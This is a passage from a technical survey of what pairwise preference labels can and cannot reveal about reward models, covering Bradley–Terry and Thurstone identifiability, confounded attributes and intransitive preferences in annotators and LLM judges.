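Fang and colleagues describe a related limit on identifying the effects of attributes. Suppose each response's score is its merit plus a bonus for headings. A's score of 2.4 could be 1.5 for merit and 0.9 for headings, or 2.4 for merit and nothing for headings. Since A has headings in every comparison, a change in merit can always offset a change in the bonus. An analyst can separate merit from the effect of something that varies between comparisons, such as a response's position on the screen. To estimate the bonus for headings, the analyst has to restrict merit, for example by assuming that the listed attributes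 account for the whole score.

### Why noise reveals size

Noise in annotators' choices makes it possible to estimate the size of the score gap between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the worse response more often when the scores are close, so a win rate of 79% for the better response implies a gap of 1.3. If annotators always chose the better response, a gap of 0.1 would fit the data as well as one of 100.

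In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for agents that act over many steps. With unlimited data, noisy comparisons reveal how much rewards differ, while noiseless comparisons reveal only their order. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The table shows what two win rates imply under logistic noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and under normal noise.

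| Win rate | Gap with logistic noise | Gap with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| 95.3% | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Larger gap divided by smaller | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The two columns use different units, but their ratios differ too, so even the claim that one preference is 2.3 times as strong as another depends on the formula.

The unit of the scores is also a convention. Knox and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as reducing the noise. A gap of 0.65 with half the noise gives the same 79% probability of preference as a gap of 1.3. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the noise level, so the gaps it fits depend on how consistently annotators choose. Two groups of annotators with the same tastes could produce reward models with different gaps if one group worked more carefully.

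Such ambiguity is harmless, according to Skalse and colleagues, if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Picking the best of 16 responses requires only their order. RLHF also requires the sizes of the rewards, because how much it changes a response's probability depends on how large the reward is. The same test applies to explanations. Checking whether an edit flips a preference requires only the order of the responses, but dividing a reward gap of 1.3 among attributes requires the size of the gap.

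An analyst must also make an assumption about what people are comparing. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. People who added up the rewards within each clip would prefer the first, since only the second contains a penalty. People who judged how far each driver departed from the best available action would prefer the second. The same label would therefore support different conclusions about the reward, depending on which comparison the analyst assumed. In an experiment with people, assuming that they judged departures from the best action predicted their choices better than assuming that they added up rewards.

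### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Psychologists met these problems long before reward models existed. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone proposed that an item's perceived quality varies from one occasion to the next around an average value. A person comparing two items chooses whichever seems better at that moment. If the variation is normal, then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2r₁₂σ₁σ₂).

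S₁ and S₂ are the items' average values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads around those averages, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two items' variations. x₁₂ is the proportion of people who choose item 1, converted into standard deviations. It is zero for 50% and 0.79 for 79%.

Pairwise choices identify only x₁₂, the difference between two items divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, whose spreads are in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. B is better than A by one unit, and C is better than B by 1.5 units. People would still choose B over A 71% of the time, and C over B just as often, because the spreads grow by the same factor as the difference.

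Comparing n items gives n(n − 1)/2 proportions, one per pair. There are 2n more unknowns than proportions, because each item has an average and a spread, and each pair has a correlation. Thurstone's simplest solution, Case V, makes all the spreads equal and all the correlations zero. He used it in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928). The Bradley–Terry model makes a similar simplification. Fang and colleagues explain that the model follows from giving every item independent noise of the same size, drawn from a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one.

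A good fit doesn't confirm such a model's assumptions. Tsai, in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models* (2000), says it is well known that models other than Case V can represent the same paired comparisons. Tsai (2001), in *Analysis of Paired Comparison Data Using Monte Carlo EM Algorithms*, attributes the problem to choices being discrete and depending only on differences.

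Having each person judge every pair helps, because the choices that tend to go together carry information about correlations. It does not remove the ambiguity. Drawing on Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone’s Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, state that a model for n items still needs n + 2 conventions. They set every spread to 1 and show that the following changes leave the fit exactly the same:

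new averages = √c × old averages

new correlations = c × old correlations + (1 − c)

new error variances = c × old error variances.

The errors are extra noise specific to each pair, and c is any positive number that keeps the correlations mathematically possible. With spreads of 1, the variance of the difference between two items is 2 − 2r. Replacing r with cr + (1 − c) multiplies that variance by c, and therefore multiplies the spread of the difference by √c. The gap between the averages is also multiplied by √c, so the probability of each choice stays the same.

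Leaving out the pair-specific errors, three versions of the egg example are:

| Correlation between liking A and liking B | Gap between averages | Spread of the difference | A chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 79% |
| 0 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 79% |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 1.73 | 79% |

The labels fit both rows equally well. In the top row, annotators who especially like A also tend to like B. In the bottom row, they tend to dislike B, as if annotators were divided between those who want structure and those who want brevity.

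Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández demonstrate this with choices by 96 female students, who said which of two famous women they would rather talk to for an hour. In their first solution, the correlation between liking Nancy Reagan and liking Hillary Clinton was −0.37. They expected a stronger negative correlation, so they set c to 1.10, the highest value the data allowed. The new solution fit the students' choices equally well, but the correlation was now −0.51. The correlation between liking Reagan and liking the athlete Jackie Joyner-Kersee changed sign, from 0.04 to −0.05, and a negative correlation between liking Clinton and liking the tennis player Jennifer Capriati became statistically significant.

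Conventions can also do harm if they do more than choose among equivalent solutions. In *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data*, Maydeu-Olivares found that his earlier conventions had restricted the model unnecessarily and often led to negative variances, which are impossible.

### Attributes that always occur together

Attribute weights have the same weakness. Suppose an analyst writes the score gap as

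w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in headings),

where a difference is 1 if only the first response has the attribute. In every pair in the dataset, the longer response has headings and the shorter one doesn't, and annotators choose the longer one 79% of the time. The labels then require only that w₁ + w₂ = 1.3. The table shows four pairs of weights that fit, with their predictions for a comparison that the dataset lacks.

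| Weight of length | Weight of headings | Long with headings beats short without | Long without headings beats short without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 | 79% | 79% |
| 0 | 1.3 | 79% | 50% |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 79% | 66% |
| 2.3 | −1.0 | 79% | 91% |

In the last row, people dislike headings. A million more labels like the existing ones would not rule out this possibility, but a modest number of labels on long responses without headings would.

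Statistical software may still return a single answer. Ridge regression, a common technique, penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it would choose 0.65 for each attribute. This equal split comes from a rule for dividing credit, as does Shapley's equal division of a joint effect, so it is not a finding about annotators.

Real attributes rarely coincide perfectly, but when they nearly do, their weights are hard to estimate. Pukdee and colleagues use a dataset's connectivity to measure how well it supports learning. For a score that is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is the amount of variation in the combination of features that varies least. Suppose the responses in every pair differ in both length and headings. If the longer response has the headings in half the pairs, the smallest eigenvalue is 1. It falls to 0.1 if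 greater length and headings go together in 95% of pairs, and to zero if they always do. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity, so it is ten times as large at 95% as at 50%.

They also calculated connectivity for real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. Another reward model had relabelled the test pairs.

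| Training data | Connectivity to test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Average score margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasise safety had the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF had slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity, so connectivity is only a rough guide to accuracy.

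### When a score exists

The examples so far have assumed that some set of scores underlies the choices. Pukdee and colleagues ask when this assumption holds. It holds exactly when each response can be assigned a strength, as in Bradley and Terry's formula, so that the odds of choosing A over B always equal A's strength divided by B's.

One situation guarantees this. Suppose that, for a given prompt, knowing which response won reveals nothing about which response lost. Let p₊(y) be how often response y appears among the winners and p₋(y) how often it appears among the losers. A beats B with frequency p₊(A)p₋(B), and B beats A with frequency p₊(B)p₋(A). Dividing one by the other gives the odds, and it follows that

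r(y) = log [ p₊(y) / p₋(y) ].

Suppose A makes up 20% of winners and 10% of losers, while B makes up 12% of winners and 22% of losers. Their scores are log(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 and log(0.12/0.22) = −0.61, so the gap is again 1.3. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever scores exist, one can construct a dataset with independent winners and losers that has the same preferences.

Under this formula, a score measures how much more common a response is among winners than among losers, whatever the reason. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can create independence deliberately by taking winners from a "good" generator and losers from a "bad" one. The ideal score then measures how much more likely the good generator is to write the response than the bad one. The Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but its scores are higher for any traits more typical of the good generator's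 responses, including traits that no reader would care about.

Two responses are not independent when developers make one by editing the other, since they then share most of their content. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit such data. The pairs that He and colleagues rewrote to train biases out of reward models are of this kind.

### What training fits when no score exists

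Training returns scores even when no scores can reproduce the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the true and predicted choice probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often annotators compare it.

The fitted scores therefore depend on which comparisons a developer happens to collect. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 79% of the time. If scores existed, the two gaps of 1.3 would add up and A would beat C 93% of the time. Instead, training has to compromise:

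| Preference | Actual rate | Fitted, equal numbers of comparisons | Fitted, ten times as many of A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 79% | 71% | 67% |
| B over C | 79% | 71% | 67% |
| A over C | 79% | 86% | 80% |

The score gap between A and B is 0.91 in one case and 0.69 in the other, although nobody has changed their mind about either response. An explanation that divides the gap among the attributes of A and B would omit part of its cause.

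The learned scores alone don't show whether scores can represent the preferences in a dataset. Pukdee and colleagues generated two artificial datasets with different preferences but the same best-fitting scores. Scores could represent the preferences in only the first dataset. With about 131,000 comparisons, the scores learned from both datasets came close to the best-fitting ones, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first dataset and 6.6 for the second.

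### Value, attention and defaults

Scores that fit every choice may still not measure what people value. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, treats each label as the result of a limited effort to evaluate two responses. The log-odds of choosing A are

ℓ = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is never negative, is how much attention the annotator gives that difference. The default η is a tendency to choose one response regardless of Δ, such as a habit of choosing the first response or a familiar format.

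Log-odds of 1.3 in favour of A are compatible with very different situations:

| Situation | β | Δ | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is moderately better and annotators notice | 1 | 1.3 | 0 |
| A is much better but the difference is hard to see | 0.25 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Annotators ignore value and follow a habit | 0 | any value | 1.3 |
| B is better but A's format attracts people | 1 | −0.7 | 2.0 |

An even split is just as ambiguous. Annotators might divide over two medical answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a dangerous error that few people notice. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". In both cases, a Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers the same score.

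Labels cannot separate the three quantities, because any values for the responses and any amounts of attention β reproduce every choice probability if the default for each pair is set to η = ℓ − βΔ. Ruling out defaults lets the labels fix the direction of each difference in value Δ but not its size, since setting β = ℓ/Δ still reproduces the probabilities for any values that put the majority's choice ahead in each pair.

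A good fit by the Bradley–Terry model does not rule out defaults. If attention is the same for every pair and the default comes from a property of each response, such as its format, the model fits exactly. Its score is β times the response's value, plus the default. If attention varies between pairs, there may be no single score that fits.

One can object that Xing's proof gives every pair its own attention and default, so each observed number depends on three unknowns. Under plausible restrictions, the data can separate some influences on the choice. Suppose annotators choose A 85% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second, which gives log-odds of 1.73 and 0.85. If position favours the first response by the same amount in both orders, that amount is 0.44, and the remaining log-odds for A are 1.29. But A has the same headings in both orders, so swapping the order cannot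 separate a habit of choosing responses with headings from a considered preference for them.

The difference between habit and value matters when a developer wants to know whether annotators would still choose A with more time, or after someone had pointed out an error, but not when predicting their next choice under the same conditions.

### Labels limit claims about people, not about networks

Most of these limits do not apply to a trained reward model, because researchers can give it any text they like. If the longer response in every labeled pair is also the one with headings, the labels cannot show whether people like headings. But researchers can have the model score the same answer with and without headings, and the network in the egg example gives the long answer exactly 0.9 points more with them.

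Pairwise data therefore cannot show whether annotators preferred length or headings, but we can test the two separately in the network because we can run it on any text. Edits, average effects and measurements of internal features all rely on this access. Running the network shows what it does with a given text, but doesn't settle every question. In the egg example, we know all four scores, yet there is still no unique way to divide the joint effect of 0.7.

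It is risky to treat the network's 0.9 as evidence about people. If no pair in the training data separated headings from length, the labels did not determine that number. It came from the base model, the random starting weights or some other feature of training, and another network trained on the same labels might give a different one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for agents, comparisons place no constraint on the reward for steps that could never occur in the training environment. If an agent later faces very different situations, the learned reward there depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm. They also prove that, for many kinds of data, a reward can be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions. The point about situations outside the training data also applies to reward models, but the stronger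 result doesn't transfer directly because it relies on rewards that depend on the next state, which has no direct counterpart when a reward model scores a finished response.

The triple spaces that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found are a likely example. Annotators probably compared few responses that differed in this way, so the effect may be weak evidence of their tastes. It still matters to developers, because a language model in training could produce such text and be rewarded for it.

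Researchers can check how far the labels determine the answer by counting the training pairs in which one attribute appears without the other. They can also train several networks on the same labels from different random starts. If the networks' scores for the edited text differ widely, the labels did not determine the answer, but agreement would not prove that they did.

### Data that would help

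The most direct way to separate the effects of length and headings is to show annotators long responses without headings and short ones with them. Other gaps need different kinds of data.

Response times can reveal the size of a difference. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

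The experiment also recorded eye movements. For the same true difference, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, as we would expect from a default. But people may also look longer at a bar they are already inclined to choose.

Xing notes that this task involved perception rather than preference. It also tested small differences, not hidden ones. An annotator who overlooks an error in a medical answer may choose quickly and confidently, so a short response time would not expose the error.

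*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on signals of preference strength, such as response time. Someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger. If the first choice took 1.2 seconds and the second 2.3, ResponseRank trains the model to put a larger gap between the scores for apples and oranges than between those for bananas and grapes. It ranks choices only within a group, such as those made by one annotator, because some people are slower than others. Under reasonable assumptions, these rankings determine the scores up to their zero point and unit, so the relative sizes of the gaps no longer depend on the exact form of the noise.

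On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators instead of response times. Ratings of preference strength, such as those in HelpSteer3-Preference, provide similar information if developers keep them.

Asking about individual features can help separate the effects of attributes that occur together. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, and also whose size or colour they preferred. Their training loss is a weighted average of the usual loss on whole mushrooms and the same loss on single features. People could also say which features had mattered. The method treats the other features as irrelevant and swaps them between the two mushrooms to create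 new training pairs with the same label.

Suppose an annotator says that A won because of its headings. The method would create a short answer with headings and a long one without, and record the short one as the winner. This label would rule out a weight of 1.3 for length and zero for headings. But nobody chose between these two answers, so the label is right only if the annotator's explanation is accurate and the features it leaves out don't matter. The reasons PRISM participants gave suggest that such explanations can leave out length even when it matters.

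Peng and colleagues also assume that the value of an item is a weighted sum of the values of its features. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, because a person may prefer a football to a basketball without having any preference about size, colour or bounce.

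## Whether one scale underlies the preferences

Preferences are intransitive when they form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. A reward model trained on cyclic preferences still gives each response a score, and even an accurate explanation of those scores could not show that the preferences formed a cycle. How much this matters depends on how often real preferences form cycles, and on what happens to preferences that only roughly fit one scale.

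### How a sensible rule makes a cycle

Careful choices can produce a cycle of preferences. For example, an annotator might choose the more accurate answer when the two differ by at least two points in accuracy, and the shorter answer otherwise.

| Answer | Accuracy | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 300 |
| B | 2 | 200 |
| C | 1 | 100 |

An annotator prefers response B to response A because their accuracy differs by only one point and B is shorter. The annotator prefers C to B for the same reason, but prefers A to C because A is two points more accurate. The annotator could truthfully explain the first two choices by brevity and the third by accuracy, yet no set of scores reproduces all three.

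*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who follows a rule of this kind. The employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two candidates score within three points of each other, the employer treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one. Tversky then tried to produce such cycles in people's choices among five gambles. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Cards showed the chance of winning as a shaded part of a disc, without numbers, so that people might overlook small differences.

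Eight students chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks, and six of them made cyclic choices. The first student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but when choosing between the gamble with the best odds and the one with the largest prize, took the best odds 85% of the time. Another student described the rule almost exactly in an interview, but when asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

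Tversky picked these eight from 18 students because their choices in a first session already leaned towards the pattern. The experiment therefore shows that cycles can occur under favourable conditions, and Tversky did not present it as a measure of how common they are. The spacing of the options also affected how many students showed the pattern. Of 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only six did when the steps in probability were larger and eight when the steps in prize money were smaller.

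### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

People often choose differently when they see the same pair again, so a definition of transitivity has to allow for variation. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still, because the two score gaps must add up. Suppose A beats B 79% of the time and B beats C 79% of the time:

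| A beats C | Fits Bradley–Terry | Strong transitivity | Weak transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 85% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | No | No | Yes |
| 40% | No | No | No |

Only the last row contains a cycle of majorities. In the third row, the majorities put the responses in a clear order, but Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce how large the majorities are.

A failure of strong transitivity does not rule out a single scale of quality. Suppose A is B with one typo corrected, and C is a very different answer that some people like and others don't. Almost everyone prefers A to B, but the typo hardly affects how either compares with C. Thurstone's law lets the noise differ between pairs, so the average qualities could be 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, while the spread of the difference is 0.1 for A and B, and 1 for either of them against C. Then A beats B 98% of the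 time, B beats C 58% of the time and A beats C 66% of the time. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 98% of the time. Training pairs in which developers made one response by editing the other may well behave like A and B.

### Consistent rankings that add up to a cycle

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when the people choosing are always consistent. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an imaginary student who offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. Two thirds of the time, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. The adviser always picks the nearer place, but teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Each day has its own consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when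 the student combines the days.

Combining the preferences of several annotators can also produce a cycle. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

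There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Averaging over any mixture of rankings therefore gives

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2.

A mixture of consistent rankings can produce three rates of 0.6, which add up to 1.8, but not three rates of 0.9, which add up to 2.7. The bound also rules out some preference rates that weak transitivity allows. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, a mixture requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time, whereas weak transitivity requires only 50%.

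Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 sets of choices from earlier studies, many of them designed to find intransitive preferences. The rates fell outside the limits in 12 sets, and the violation was statistically significant in only four, about as many as chance would produce. They also cite Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne, who reanalyzed Tversky's gambles in 1985 with a corrected statistical test and found only one significant violation of weak transitivity.

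People can pass the test without being consistent. Someone who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the other option by mistake a third of the time, produces the same rates as the adviser. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs all three choices from the same person on the same occasion. The method of Regenwetter and colleagues also treats repeated choices as independent draws from the mixture, an assumption that Birnbaum disputes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011). Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of Tversky's experiment in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and report that many individuals violated weak transitivity in predictable ways.

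It is still unclear how often one person's preferences are truly cyclic. A reward model's labels come from many annotators, so any cycles in them are more likely to come from mixing different people's preferences. This mixing also makes the preferences harder to explain. If some annotators favour A for its accuracy and others favour B for its brevity, a single set of weights for accuracy and brevity may describe none of them.

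### Separating the score from the cycle

When no set of scores fits exactly, an analyst can measure how far the preferences are from fitting. Let ℓ(A, B) be the logarithm of the odds that A beats B. If scores exist, ℓ(A, B) is the score of A minus the score of B, so the scores cancel around any cycle:

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0.

Xing proves the converse too. If the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, then scores exist.

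If the sums are not zero, the analyst can look for the scores whose gaps come closest to the log-odds. This means choosing the scores s that minimise

Σ (frequency of the pair) × (ℓ(i, j) − (sᵢ − sⱼ))².

The gaps between these scores are the score part of the preferences, and what remains is the cyclic part. Their weighted sums of squares add up to the total, so the cyclic part can be expressed as a share. Xing credits the use of this split in ranking to earlier work by Xiaoye Jiang and others (2011). In these examples, annotators compare each pair equally often:

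| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 79% | 93% | 0% |
| 79% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| 60% | 88% | 60% | 31% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 100% |

In the last row, the closest scores are all equal. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would predict an even split for every pair, and someone reading its scores would conclude that annotators could not tell the responses apart.

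The third row comes from an example in which Xing shows that the fitted scores can put responses in the wrong order. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer the better response in every pair, but they notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the others. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry scores come out at about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C:

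| Preference | Actual rate | Rate from fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score because, when every pair is compared equally often, it ranks responses by their total wins. B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, even though A beats B when the two are compared directly. More labels of the same kind would not change the ranking.

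B's lead of 0.12 over A exists because C loses so heavily to B. The fitted ranking could be defended as a reasonable summary, since B wins more often overall, but that defence does not extend to an explanation of why the reward model prefers B to A. An analyst could divide the lead among length, headings and tone in a way that is exactly right about the network, but the division would not explain a human preference for B over A, because the annotators prefer A.

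The majorities in this example do not form a cycle, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 would put every pair in the right order. Training does not find these scores because it fits the sizes of the majorities as well as their directions.

### A test on Arena votes

Xing looked for a cyclic part in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes between pairs of language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing analyzed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic share was 4.2%.

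Chance alone creates some cyclic share, because observed win rates never match the true ones exactly. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, used them to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes, and measured the cyclic share of each. The share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of the simulations. A share of 4.2% or more had a probability of 0.008, so the votes are unlikely to come from any single set of scores.

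The misfit is small, though. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, on a scale where predicting a vote perfectly gains one bit over a coin flip. Part of that loss comes from sampling noise, and a rough correction reduces it to 0.0013 bits. Equal scores for the pure cycle of 60% majorities in the earlier table would lose 0.029 bits, more than eight times the uncorrected figure. No single group of three models stood out as a cycle, and the evidence of misfit comes from many slight discrepancies together.

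The result also depends on how the analysis treats ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the probability rose to 0.06 for the same pairs. When Xing also included pairs that were compared less often, there was no significant effect.

These votes rank language models, while a reward model ranks responses to one prompt. A language model might win on programming questions and lose on poetry, so the overall win rates mix different rankings, just as the adviser's choices mix different days. A reward model can score the responses to each prompt separately, so it could reproduce a cycle among language models even if the responses to each prompt form no cycle. The Arena result therefore does not show that scalar reward models fail to rank responses to a single prompt.

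Many preference datasets cannot show such a failure because they contain only one pair of responses for each prompt. A cycle can appear only if there are at least three responses to the same prompt and each pair is compared separately.

### Cycles in language-model judges

A pairwise judge's preferences can also form cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges compare answers from three language models to the same instruction. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which models wrote the answers. Its rate was highest when the three models were similarly good. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.9% to 22.9%.

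A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. On more than 96% of instructions, its verdict on at least one pair depended on the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where it gave the same verdict in both orders, so order is not the only cause of cycles. Asking the judges to reason before deciding made them less sensitive to order but more often intransitive.

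The cycles almost vanished when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. Among 20 language models, they found no case in which one model usually beat a second, the second usually beat a third and the third usually beat the first. The win rates still showed small departures from a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so a single scale would give them equal win rates against Claude 3 Opus, but the rates were 72% and 68%.

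*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure of 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max because it measures the share of responses that belong to any group linked by a loop of preferences. It treats a verdict that changes with the order of the responses as a tie, which links them both ways. If the judge prefers A to B but ties both with C, all three responses count as non-transitive. A judge that notices only large differences would often give such verdicts, even if its preferences came from one scale.

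Yu and colleagues removed the comparisons that caused these loops, about a fifth of the data, and trained smaller judges on the rest. The share of non-transitive responses fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Making preferences more consistent therefore may not bring them much closer to human ones.

### Several orderings in one model's choices

The cycles in a language model's choices could also come from a mixture, as the adviser's did. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this with seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They also chose which of two people a runaway car should kill, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine project. Each task had 50 items, and each model saw every pair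 repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings.

The team first tested whether noise around a single ordering could explain how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity. The departures were too large in nearly all cases. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. The departures remained significant when the team looked at one wording and one order at a time.

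Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. For each choice, it picks ordering k with probability πₖ and then compares the items' scores within that ordering, so that

P(i over j) = Σ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ].

Here θᵢₖ is item i's score in ordering k, and αₖ is the probability that the choice is made by coin flip, which allows for a model whose output states that it is choosing at random. The table shows the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out.

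| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

A model may have several orderings because it has several sets of values, or just because its knowledge is muddled. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st by population in its main ordering but third in two others, which together had 41% of the weight. Denver is actually 19th. Averaging those orderings would give Denver a middling score and hide the inconsistency.

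People's answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas also split into several orderings. One, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured doctors, executives and other law-abiding, high-status people over them. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the first. Someone explaining the answers with average weights would conclude that people moderately favour protecting the vulnerable, although many of the choices fit a strong preference one way or the other.

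The mixture usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. This casts doubt on some of the counts, such as the 4.86 effective orderings of city populations that the method found for OLMo 3 7B. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

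A mixture also cannot fully explain the departures from strong transitivity. The departures were significant for every model and task when the team held the wording and order fixed, yet in several of those cases the method found only one ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between items, as in the corrected-typo example, can look like several orderings. They suggest checking the orderings against the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

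### Models that can represent a cycle

Developers who want to keep cycles in the preferences can train a general preference model. Like the function g in Pref-SHAP, it compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one, and it returns the probability that one is preferred to the other.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) make the theoretical case for such models in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They show that, ties aside, scores can reproduce the direction of every majority preference if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. They also prove that if at least three people rank n responses at random, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. The result also holds for some distributions in which certain rankings are more likely than others.

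With only three people and three responses, random rankings produce a cycle about 6% of the time. Real annotators agree more than that, because almost everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish. The theorem also concerns whether any cycle exists, wherever it occurs among the responses. If the only cycle among 100 responses involves three poor ones, scores cannot represent the preferences perfectly, but this doesn't affect a developer who only wants the best response.

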